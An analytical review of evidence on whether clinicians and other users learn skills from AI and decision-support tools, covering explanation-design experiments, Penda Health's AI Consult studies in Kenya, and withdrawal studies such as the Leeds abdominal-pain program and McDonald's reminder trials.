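A later experiment from the same Harvard group shows that people can learn even when the software gives them the answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 US adults to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old who wanted both stronger muscles and more flexibility. Participants decided five cases alone, then 14 with or without a simulated AI, then five more alone.

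An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with a likely mistake, which the researchers predicted from the choices of earlier participants who had no AI. For the 62-year-old, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which builds more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility. Another group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better than their own.

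| Group | Correct during the 14 middle cases | Correct afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation, ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Own choice first, then contrast with it | 57% | 43% |
| Recommendation, contrast with a likely mistake | 56% | 47% |

The AI groups made equally good decisions while they had help. Afterwards, people who had read explanations that drew a contrast with a likely mistake did eight percentage points better (0.35 standard deviations) than people who had read ordinary explanations. People who chose first didn't learn significantly more than those who read ordinary explanations.

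The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues dropped participants in the AI groups who scored below 20% during the assisted cases, but don't describe the same filter for the group without AI. This could have made the AI groups look better. It matters less for comparisons among the AI groups, because all of them were filtered.

These results count against a strict version of the idea that people must reach the answer themselves. They don't show that contrast alone is enough, because Gajos and Mamykina also described their explanations as contrastive, and people who got them with a recommendation learned nothing measurable from them. Repetition may partly explain the difference. The nutrition participants saw each explanation once, while the exercise participants had 14 chances to learn how the same few factors (intensity, goals and preferences) determine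 a choice. The exercise participants may have learned something even from ordinary explanations, although that gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A doctor who sees similar advice every week is more like the exercise participants.

In the exercise experiment, the AI gave wrong advice in four of the 14 cases. On those cases, participants with AI chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it. Participants with AI followed the wrong advice more than half the time, whichever explanation they saw and even when they had committed to an answer first. The final test produced only one overall score, so it couldn't show whether participants had learned false rules from those cases. Participants' sense of their own competence also did not indicate how much they had learned.

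In both sets of experiments the researchers decided how much help people saw, whereas chatbot users decide this for themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 participants practised fractions with an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request, then took a test without it. During practice, some of them saw messages about how often they were asking for answers and what this meant for their skills. These messages roughly halved the odds that people requested a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 50%. For example, if participants who saw no messages got 60% of the test right, those who saw them would get about 69%.

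Maier and colleagues also tried giving people ten points for a correct answer with little or no help and one point for a correct answer after seeing the solution. This made no detectable difference to requests or test scores, which suggests that people asked for answers more because they didn't realise how much it would hurt their learning than because they wanted to save effort. But points in an online experiment are a weak incentive, and a hospital could offer stronger ones.

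### Tests with clinicians and trainees

No published experiment appears to have had practising clinicians decide one case unaided, get advice from a decision-support tool on a related case, and then decide a new case unaided, with a suitable comparison group. This seems to be true even of experiments with no delay before the new case. The gap is large because the tools clinicians now use most closely resemble the design in the first nutrition experiment, which showed an answer and its reasons together.

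Clinicians might learn more than the nutrition participants, who hadn't asked for advice. A doctor who types a question into OpenEvidence has already noticed that she doesn't know something, so she may read the reasons more closely. This would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so.

Some studies come close to measuring learning but don't test physicians afterward without the tool. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an online study in which physicians answered 16 questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, saw a model's answer with its cited documents, judged whether each document supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Physicians might learn from judging the documents, but the session ended after the last question, with no new cases on the same topics. Eight more questions would probably have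 added about ten minutes and made it possible to measure learning.

This is typical of the field. Jackson and colleagues looked for three outcomes in their 45 studies of clinicians using AI: attitudes to the software, decisions to accept or reject its advice, and performance with it. They didn't look for knowledge without the software. Trials with students can have the same limitation. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) tested whether access to ChatGPT improved decisions during a trauma simulation by giving it to some teams of final-year students and not others.

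A trial with 64 junior ophthalmologists included a later test without AI. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) reports that 87.5% of those with ChatGPT completed a two-week project to build software that identifies cataracts, compared with 25% of those without it. After two weeks away from the chatbot, 41.2% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project on their own, which suggests that some had learned a skill that lasted at least two weeks. However, the skill was building AI software, and the published summary gives no figure for how the other group did on the second project.

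Other experiments with trainees test AI as a study aid. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had trained with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points, those who had trained with an expert teacher averaged 54, and those who had studied alone averaged 38. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents who studied with AI did better on an exam soon afterwards than those who used traditional resources, and residents who also discussed the material with a teacher did best.

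These trials show that trainees can learn from AI when learning is the purpose and time is set aside for it. They provide little evidence about whether a busy resident learns from looking up a dose. The amount of practice also varied widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reviews two trials with medical students, one on hip fractures and one on chest X-rays. Students got better at finding hip fractures after training on 100 cases with AI. In the chest X-ray trial, students who trained with AI did no better than the control group, but they had only 15 cases and a less accurate algorithm.

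In an experiment with thyroid scans, readers scored higher with AI advice than without it. According to *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, and their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. With AI advice, their accuracy rose at once to 75.8%.

Delayed tests are even rarer. *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system*, a study of orthodontic residents, reported better case analysis after AI training but measured only immediate results. Longer follow-up is feasible, at least with students. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) designed a comparison of long-term memory after AI-assisted and traditional study, in which 149 medical students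 in India each tried both.

There is slightly more evidence for older reference tools, but it is inconsistent. In the review by Maggio and colleagues, four studies measured unaided knowledge or skill, and their results ranged from a loss of 0.35 standard deviations to a gain of 1.34. The review's text describes all four as non-randomised, but its table lists two of them, with 12 and 30 participants, as randomised trials.

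### Reference use and examination scores

Researchers can compare residents' scores on regular examinations with their logged use of reference tools without running an experiment. Such studies tend to find that heavier users score higher. McDonald, Zeger and Kolars (2007), in *Factors Associated with Medical Knowledge Acquisition During Internal Medicine Residency*, found that each 100 hours of UpToDate use was associated with a 3.7% higher score among US residents. *Impact of general medicine rotation training on the in-training examination scores*, a study of 11,244 residents in Japan, also linked UpToDate use to higher scores, but relied on self-reported use.

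Kataoka, Nishizaki and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital Use of a Web-Based Clinical Knowledge Support System*, analyzed usage logs from 215 Japanese teaching hospitals instead of those reports. On the 54 examination questions that the researchers thought UpToDate might help with, residents averaged 26.9 points at high-use hospitals and 26.2 at low-use hospitals. After adjustment for other factors, each doubling of page views per physician was associated with an extra 0.36 points (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.59).

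The dates make it hard to attribute this to learning from the tool. The page views are from 2017 to 2019, and the residents sat the examination in January 2021. Japanese residents start work in April, so first-year residents, about half of the sample, can't have viewed any of these pages as residents. The researchers deliberately chose the earlier period to indicate how strongly each hospital encouraged evidence-based practice. Residents may well learn more at hospitals that encourage it strongly, but perhaps mainly from their seniors.

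High-use hospitals may also attract better residents. They were larger, treated more emergencies and paid less, about ¥330,000 a month compared with ¥370,000. A hospital that can fill its places on lower pay may have more applicants to choose from. Kataoka and colleagues adjusted for size and emergency work but not for pay, and they had no measure of what residents knew when they arrived.

Heavy users of a reference tool can outscore light users even if nobody learns from it. Suppose keen residents score 70% and the others score 60%, whether or not they use the tool. The two groups are the same size, and 80% of the keen residents are heavy users, compared with 40% of the others. Heavy users will then average 66.7% and light users 62.5%, a gap of more than four points.

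The same problem affects studies of AI. In *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis*, 72 emergency interns chose how to study. On an earlier assessment, those who used AI had averaged 73.7, those who combined it with textbooks 76.5, and those who used only textbooks 68.2. Both groups that used AI therefore already had an advantage before any later comparison. Statistical matching can reduce that advantage, but only for characteristics that researchers measured.

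Knowledge could also drive tool use, because residents who know more may notice more questions worth asking. Residents may use a reference tool to revise for the examination. They would learn from this, but not as a by-product of treating patients. At most, these studies make a large harmful effect of reference tools look less likely. Those tools made residents read a page, so even this conclusion may not apply to tools that write the answer for them.

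### Choosing what clinicians see first

The experiments suggest four ways to present help, though nobody has compared all four with clinicians.

| What the user sees first | Decisions with help | Time | Unaided learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, with reasons | Better, unless the advice is wrong | Usually the least | None detected by Gajos and Mamykina; clearer gains for Buçinca and colleagues when the reasons addressed a likely mistake |
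| A request for her own answer | About as good as with the answer first | An extra step | None detected by Gajos and Mamykina; some for Buçinca and colleagues, but no clear advantage over the answer first |
| Evidence without an answer | Better, with evidence that was always correct | Probably more | Clear short-term gains |
| A question or hint | Little evidence from clinicians | Probably the most | Promising in education, untested in routine care |

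Evidence on decision quality gives little reason to show the AI's opinion before clinicians form their own rather than after. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources in both orders. Other experiments found that asking people for their own answer first reduced over-reliance. The exercise experiment found no such reduction, and its participants felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised a choice they had already made.

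Giving clinicians the answer first can save time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers averaged 136 seconds per brain scan with AI and 179 without it. Language models may not save time, because clinicians have to question them and read their replies. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 but took longer to make them.

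People learn most when a tool gives them evidence without an answer, but this approach may be hard to use in medicine. Participants in the nutrition study had two options, and a single fact was enough to choose between them. A doctor choosing among seven drugs for a patient with three diseases might need a page of facts, and she could combine them wrongly. For an urgent decision, the tool should give her the answer.

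Questions and hints have the strongest support in education. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment in which school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better than other students during practice but worse on the later examination. Students who used a version restricted to hints did not do worse on the examination. In *Structuring versus Problematizing*, Käser (2026) had 63 trainee pharmacy technicians work through cases with an AI pharmacist that either guided them through the steps or challenged their reasoning. Both approaches helped them use diagnostic strategies, including in new cases, but there was no group without the AI pharmacist. Experienced doctors would probably tolerate very little of either approach while a patient is waiting.

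A tool can use different designs for different questions. Suppose a doctor asks 15 questions a day and needs 40 seconds longer when she sees the evidence before the answer. Showing the evidence first would add ten minutes to her day if the tool did it for every question, but only two if it did so for three non-urgent ones. For the rest, the tool could answer at once and explain why its answer differs from the choice most doctors would make. In the exercise experiment, that kind of explanation improved learning without making decisions noticeably worse, so it is probably the easiest change for a developer to test first.

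## Finding signs of learning in routine patient records

Test cases take clinicians away from their patients, which may be one reason so few hospitals use them. Hospitals could instead look for signs of learning in routine records, which would take less of their clinicians' time. Some tools score a clinician's entry before showing her any advice, so they keep a record of her first attempt. If her first attempts contain fewer faults over the months, she may have learned from the advice on earlier patients.

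Suppose a decision-support tool shows a warning whenever a clinician enters an antibiotic for ordinary diarrhoea. In January she enters the drug, reads the warning and deletes the drug. By March she no longer enters it. Her final records show no antibiotic in either month, so the change is visible only in what she first entered.

A clinician's first entry is closer to unaided performance than the final record, which she completes with the advice in front of her. It isn't quite unaided, because she knows that software will check it, and that could make her more careful or more careless.

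### How AI Consult reviews a visit

The main evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of AI Consult that Penda introduced in January 2025.

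The software divides a visit into five parts: vital signs and main complaint, notes on the history and examination, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. When the clinician moves on from one part, the software sends the record so far to a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can then leave her plan unchanged.

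In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. The model returned a red alert because the stool test had found no parasites, and the clinician removed the drug. Penda had included a summary of clinical guidelines in the model's instructions, but the example alerts published by Korom and colleagues don't cite any guideline or trial. Clinicians could learn a rule of practice from such alerts, but they are unlikely to learn about the research behind it.

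From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", scoring every entry without displaying anything. These scores make the study valuable, because most hospitals have none for clinicians who don't see the advice. The final comparison covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, though their two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579.

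Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. Because the physicians rated final records, these gains reflect how clinicians performed with the tool's help.

### Started red and left in red

Korom and colleagues report two measures that are easy to confuse. A visit "started red" if the model's first response in any part of the visit was red, and was "left in red" if the last response in any part was red. If a clinician prescribes metronidazole and removes it after a red alert, the visit counts as started red but not left in red.

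The share of visits left in red mainly measures whether clinicians act on alerts. At the start it was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. By the end it had dropped to 20% with the tool and was still about 40% without it. The drop could happen without any learning if clinicians made the same mistakes as before and corrected more of them.

The share that started red is the better sign of learning. It fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) presents this as proof that clinicians "learned to avoid common pitfalls". The claim may be right, but OpenAI made the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a good reason to look at the other explanations.

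The "difference-in-differences" is the tool group's change minus the comparison group's change, as in the formula for the learning effect. Here a fall is an improvement. The result depends on where in the 45–50% range the comparison group began and ended.

| Comparison group | Change without the tool | Change with the tool | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 points | −10 points | −10 points |
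| Rose from 45% to 50% | +5 points | −10 points | −15 points |
| Fell from 50% to 45% | −5 points | −10 points | −5 points |

Korom and colleagues describe the comparison group as steady, so a fall of about 10 points is the best single estimate. The smallest estimate is right only if the two groups began five points apart, which random assignment makes less likely but doesn't rule out. The study gives no confidence interval for this result, and with only 106 clinicians, a few people's habits could change the result noticeably.

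For treatment decisions alone, Korom and colleagues put the fall in red responses at 10–15 points and conclude that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7–10 patients. But they count every red response as an error and every other response as correct. The independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red response for treatment, 54% of those that ended with a yellow and 34% of those that ended with a green. If those rates also apply to first entries, turning 10–15 reds per 100 visits into greens would prevent about one error for every 20–30 patients, and turning them into yellows would prevent about one for every 50–70.

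For tests, the colour didn't predict the physicians' ratings. The physicians found errors in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green. Some visits presumably started red because of a test order that a physician would have accepted.

### Other explanations for the fall

Penda's managers did a great deal to change clinicians' behaviour during the study. In the first month, many clinicians with the tool ignored red alerts. From 1 March, experienced colleagues coached them each week, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on an alert. Managers also told each clinician what share of her visits had ended with a red alert unresolved and how she ranked among her peers. The gap between the groups became clear in the seven weeks from 1 March.

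Clinicians may therefore have learned from colleagues. They may also have already known the right answer and taken more care once managers were counting. Coaching focused on alerts that clinicians left unresolved, but the easiest way to leave fewer visits in red is to avoid triggering the alert. The comparison group can't help distinguish between these explanations, because its members had no alerts to act on and no personal scores. At best, the study measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

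Another possibility is that clinicians learned to write notes that met the tool's criteria. The model relies on the written record, so it can't distinguish a clinician who examines a child's chest without recording it from one who never examines it. During the study, notes grew from about 500 to 600 characters in the tool group and from 400 to 490 in the other group. Some of the extra text surely reflects better care, since recording a breathing rate usually means counting it, but some may describe things clinicians were already doing.

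Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the tool group, while the physicians found 13% fewer. For errors in taking the history, the figures were 47% and 32%. The researchers suggest that the gap might be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who had adapted their notes to one OpenAI model may have received better ratings from another. The started-red rate also comes from a language model's ratings, so the same effect could make clinicians appear to have learned more than they did.

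A study in Nigeria shows how much written records can differ from the care patients receive. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a plan for each of 660 patients. The software saved this first plan, showed the worker feedback from a language model, and saved the revised plan. A physician then saw the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

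The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. This shows that better notes can persuade a reader even when the plan is no better for the patient. The health workers weren't treating anyone and may have taken less care than Penda's clinicians, so the result doesn't show that Penda's records were misleading.

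The saved first plans from Kano could also be used to test for learning. Each health worker saw 25–40 patients, so researchers could compare her first plans for early patients with those for later ones. There would be no comparison group, though, because every worker received feedback.

Advice early in a visit can also improve later entries in the same visit. If a red alert prompts a clinician to ask about vomiting, she may choose a better drug, so that her first treatment entry is green. As clinicians pay more attention to alerts, fewer treatments will start red, even if no one remembers the advice the next day. Korom and colleagues correctly argue that a first treatment entry comes before any advice on treatment, but it still comes after advice on the history, the tests and the diagnosis.

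To deal with this problem, they looked only at the vital signs, main complaint and clinical notes, which clinicians enter first. They report the same fall in these entries, which would largely rule out the effect of earlier advice. A little could remain, because an alert about vital signs might improve the notes that follow. However, they caption the supporting chart as showing final responses, which would mean it counts visits whose final response was red and would contradict the text. Even if the text is right, the check doesn't address coaching or changes in how clinicians write, either of which could improve the history as much as the rest of the record.

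Changes to the software are less of a worry. During the first month Penda adjusted the model's instructions to prevent needless alerts, and looser thresholds would produce fewer reds even if clinicians didn't change. But the software also scored the comparison group, whose rate of reds didn't fall. Penda also made the tool faster that month, which probably helped clinicians see alerts in time to act on them. That may explain why the groups didn't diverge sooner.

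A clinician can also lower her rate of red first responses by finishing each note before clicking elsewhere. The software reviews an entry when she leaves the field, so if she stops halfway through to check a test result, the first response may be red only because the note is incomplete. Something like this seems to happen in the comparison group, where 45–50% of visits started red and only about 40% ended red, although nobody saw an alert. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to finish the note first.

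Some learning still seems likely. The typical clinician with the tool saw 395 patients during the study, so about 140–180 of her visits would have started red. In the exercise experiment, people learned from only 14 assisted cases. Clinicians in an anonymous survey called AI Consult "a learning tool" and wrote that it sharpened their skills, although only 36 of the 57 replied. One also wrote that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. If so, the comparison group was learning too, and the study underestimates the effect.

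Researchers could rule out more of these explanations by randomly choosing which topics each clinician gets alerts about and scoring her first entries on all of them. General coaching and more careful writing should improve entries on both sets of topics, so an extra improvement on the topics with alerts would be much better evidence of learning. For safety, researchers would have to limit the experiment to low-risk topics. Taking the tool away is an even stronger test, because clinicians then have no alert to avoid.

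### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial that tested whether AI Consult helps patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

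Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference was therefore not statistically significant, though a modest benefit remains possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful benefit.

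When a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed records from 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating for the notes, the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% greater with the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever. These comparisons involved few patients (315 for antibiotics), so they may have missed real improvements. Still, clinicians' writing may have improved more than their decisions.

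The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and didn't follow it in the rest. The panel judged 716 of their responses (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses were among the other 805.

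Penda's clinicians seem to have relied on the tool too little, although discussions of these tools usually focus on over-reliance. Under-reliance probably also limited their learning. A clinician who dismisses a valid alert unread learns nothing from it, although one who reads it and keeps her plan might act differently next time.

The trial didn't test what clinicians knew or could do without the tool. The panel rated final records, which clinicians in the tool group had completed with the tool's help. The trial also can't confirm the earlier fall in started-red rates, because the researchers switched the tool off for the control group and didn't report those rates. They added no incentives to use the tool, so a similar fall in the trial would have been harder to attribute to coaching.

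Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the tool "helps us remember protocols and new guidelines". As with the trial alerts in Cleveland, clinicians could be learning from the tool or just being reminded by it.

### Earlier use of the tool

Some of the trial's control clinicians had probably used AI Consult before. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network, and the researchers made new group assignments. Many clinicians who lacked the tool in May could well have had it in March. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted one analysis for experience and time at Penda but didn't report who had used the tool before.

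If clinicians had learned from using the tool earlier, the difference between the groups would have been smaller. Suppose half of the clinicians in each group had already used the tool, and this had permanently cut their started-red rate from 45% to 35%. The other half start at 45%, and those in the tool group fall to 35% as they learn from it. The control group then averages 40% and the tool group 35%, so the trial would show a difference of five percentage points instead of ten.

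If the clinicians had forgotten everything in those four days, earlier use would have made no difference. The size of the problem depends on how much they remembered, which nobody measured. Earlier use is unlikely to be the main reason the trial found no clear benefit for patients, because treatment failure was so rare. It also wouldn't have reduced the help that clinicians got from live alerts. A software error that briefly gave some control clinicians access probably mattered even less, since it affected only 45 visits.

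Clinicians in both groups could also have used an older version of the tool. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examined 258,106 visits to Penda's clinics between February and October 2024. Clinicians then had to press a button to get advice, which they did in 4% of visits at the start and 47% by the end. They had therefore probably learned some of what they could from the tool before the 2025 study began.

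The button let clinicians choose the kind of advice they wanted. A "comprehensive" answer ran to several paragraphs and usually included a teaching point, while a "summarised" answer was one paragraph of practical steps. Eight of the people whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed said the tool was useful for learning, but clinicians chose the summary in 61% of their requests and the comprehensive answer in only 15%. One clinician explained that the summary saved time but the longer answer was better for learning.

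Some clinicians pressed the button only for difficult cases, and others mainly to confirm a decision. The 2025 version reviews every visit, so it can catch mistakes that a confident clinician would never have asked about. But clinicians may pay less attention to answers they didn't ask for.

Clinicians could also have learned incorrect things. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians used the older version. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 of these visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

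The started-red rate can't detect this kind of false learning, because the same model gives the advice and scores the entries. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the older version sometimes mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. If the newer version made the same mistake, a clinician who stopped prescribing the syrup would start fewer visits in red, which would look like an improvement even though she had learned something false.

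### When the model changes

Both the 2025 study and the trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has since been replaced by much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark", meaning that the results describe what one model could do at one time. A better model would presumably give fewer mistaken alerts, and clinicians might learn more from alerts they had reason to trust. They might also become more willing to rely on the software instead of their own reasoning.

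A new model also changes what counts as red. If a clinic switches to a stricter one halfway through a study, more visits will start red even if clinicians are improving. Researchers can avoid this by saving every first entry and rescoring them all with a single model, preferably one that clinicians have never used. Physicians who don't know an entry's date or study group could then check a sample of the scores.

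## Removing the tool to see what clinicians retain or have lost

A withdrawal study compares clinicians before, during and after they use a tool, to see what lasts once it is gone. Researchers have to remove the tool to see what clinicians do alone, because a clinician who knows that software will score her first entry isn't quite working alone. Few hospitals will switch off a tool they like for research, so most of the evidence comes from trials that reached their planned end. The largest study was possible only because a software company took money from an opioid manufacturer to add a biased alert, and later removed the alert.

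### Four patterns

Suppose clinicians order a recommended test for 60% of suitable patients before they get a tool and for 80% while they have it. A comparison group that never has the tool stays at 60%. Six months after the tool is removed, the results could look like any of the first three rows below. The last row shows a different case, in which the tool recommends a drug for patients who shouldn't have it.

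| Invented result | Before | With the tool | Six months after removal | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain stays | 60% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| The gain fades | 60% | 80% | 62% | 10% |
| Performance falls below its starting level | 60% | 80% | 52% | −40% |
| A wrong habit stays | 5% | 15% | 14% | 90% |

The last column divides what is left of the effect by its size while the tool was running:

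**Retained share = (after − before) ÷ (during − before)**

If the comparison group changes, researchers subtract its change from both the numerator and the denominator. At Penda Health, where the rate of red alerts fell, removing AI Consult could produce any of these patterns.

Researchers have to look for wrong habits separately, because an overall score can hide them just as it hides false beliefs.

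The results also depend on when clinicians are tested. If they score 78% a week after removal and 62% after six months, a study that stops at one week will report a lasting gain. A good score at six months may not come from memory, since staff may still be using a checklist they wrote while they had the tool.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Some of the earliest withdrawal results come from Leeds, England, where F. T. de Dombal and colleagues built a program in the early 1970s to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a structured form, and the program compared them with the records of earlier patients using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Suppose appendicitis and harmless pain are equally common, and a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with harmless pain. A patient with that symptom then has an 80% chance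 of appendicitis (0.60 ÷ 0.75). The program repeated this calculation for each symptom and each possible diagnosis.

In the team's 1974 trial, clinicians' own diagnoses improved while the program was running and reverted after the trial ended. In 1975, unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while clinicians received feedback on their performance, then fell back when the feedback stopped. Both results fit the second row of the table.

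The clinicians may have forgotten what they had learned, or made less effort once nobody was scoring them. Staff turnover could also produce this pattern, because junior doctors in British hospitals changed posts often. If every doctor who reached 84% stayed at that level, but half of them left and their replacements started at 73%, the hospital's average would drop to 78.5% even though nobody had forgotten anything. Researchers therefore need to follow individual doctors, not just departments, after the tool is removed.

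*Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) describes how the feedback worked at a Leeds hospital. Doctors diagnosed each of 1,196 patients using a structured case sheet, and the program then made its own diagnosis. At regular intervals, the doctors saw how they and the program had done. Their accuracy for surgical disorders rose from 40% before the study to 61%, compared with 69.9% for the program. The share of patients they sent home without ill effects rose from 20% to 39%.

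These doctors committed to a diagnosis before the program produced one, so their improvement comes close to a gain in unaided performance. But the study had no comparison group, and the case sheet may have helped them regardless of what they learned from the feedback.

A larger study tried to separate the parts of the package. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, report results from eight hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the system:

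| What the doctors had | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Structured forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback on their own results | 68% or more at every hospital |

Doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose by 19 percentage points with forms and a computer, and by 11 with paper forms alone. Some of the overall improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis at all, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients without a first diagnosis fell from 14% to about 2%.

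Graham Sutton's central argument in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a critical review of the field, was that much of the effect came from collecting data in a structured way and some from audit, the regular feedback to clinicians about their results. Sutton thought future work should concentrate on those and leave the computer aside, and accused the studies of poor design and selective reporting.

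Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, then tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and clinicians were right in 65%. Doctors are unlikely to improve much by copying a program that is less accurate than they are, which supports Sutton's explanation that forms and feedback produced the improvement. However, doctors in the larger study did eight points better with forms and a computer than with forms alone. Sutton's explanation probably accounts for more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

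The forms also make it harder to conclude that doctors improved because they learned. A form that asks where the pain began helps a doctor much as an on-screen reminder does. If a hospital removes the computer but keeps the forms, doctors still have help.

The best evidence that doctors can manage without live advice comes from a later study of 12,506 patients at two hospitals, one in London and one in Yorkshire. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared three kinds of help for inexperienced doctors: structured forms alone, forms plus live computer advice, and forms plus a computer teaching package. Doctors did better with live advice than with forms alone. Those who had studied the teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice, so they must have used what they learned from it at the bedside. But these doctors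 had set out to learn, so this isn't incidental learning, and the published summary includes no follow-up after the teaching stopped.

One hospital that kept using the Leeds system maintained its gains for a decade, so the benefit can last as long as the system is in use. Junior doctors came and went during that time, and each new group presumably reached the same standard with the system's help. But the result doesn't show how well any of them would have done without it.

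In Leeds, Adams and colleagues wrote that it would be a serious drawback if doctors were to "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their own ability to decide. They concluded that this hadn't happened, but they had little evidence for this because they didn't report how the doctors performed after going back to work without the system.

### Reminders for things doctors already know

McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders*, describes a crossover experiment at a clinic in Indianapolis. One group of residents got printed reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped, so the first group lost its reminders. Physicians responded to 51% of the events that needed action when they had reminders and 22% when they didn't.

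Because the two groups of residents swapped conditions, McDonald could test whether any learning lasted. If the residents who had reminders first had learned the rules, they should have responded to more events once the reminders stopped than the other group did when it began the study unaided. McDonald found no significant effect of order, so there was no clear sign that residents had learned from the reminders.

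McDonald's explanation was that the residents hadn't needed teaching. Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, summarises this as human frailty rather than ignorance. A doctor can know that a patient needs a potassium test and still overlook it when no reminder appears.

Two other results support this reading. Physicians at every level of training responded about twice as often with reminders. If ignorance had been the problem, the least experienced should have gained the most. In a two-year trial published in 1984, McDonald and others compared what residents intended to do in given situations with what they did. Intentions explained about a third of the variation in responses among the 61 residents who received reminders, but didn't predict responses at all among the 54 who didn't. The reminders seem to have helped doctors do what they already meant to do.

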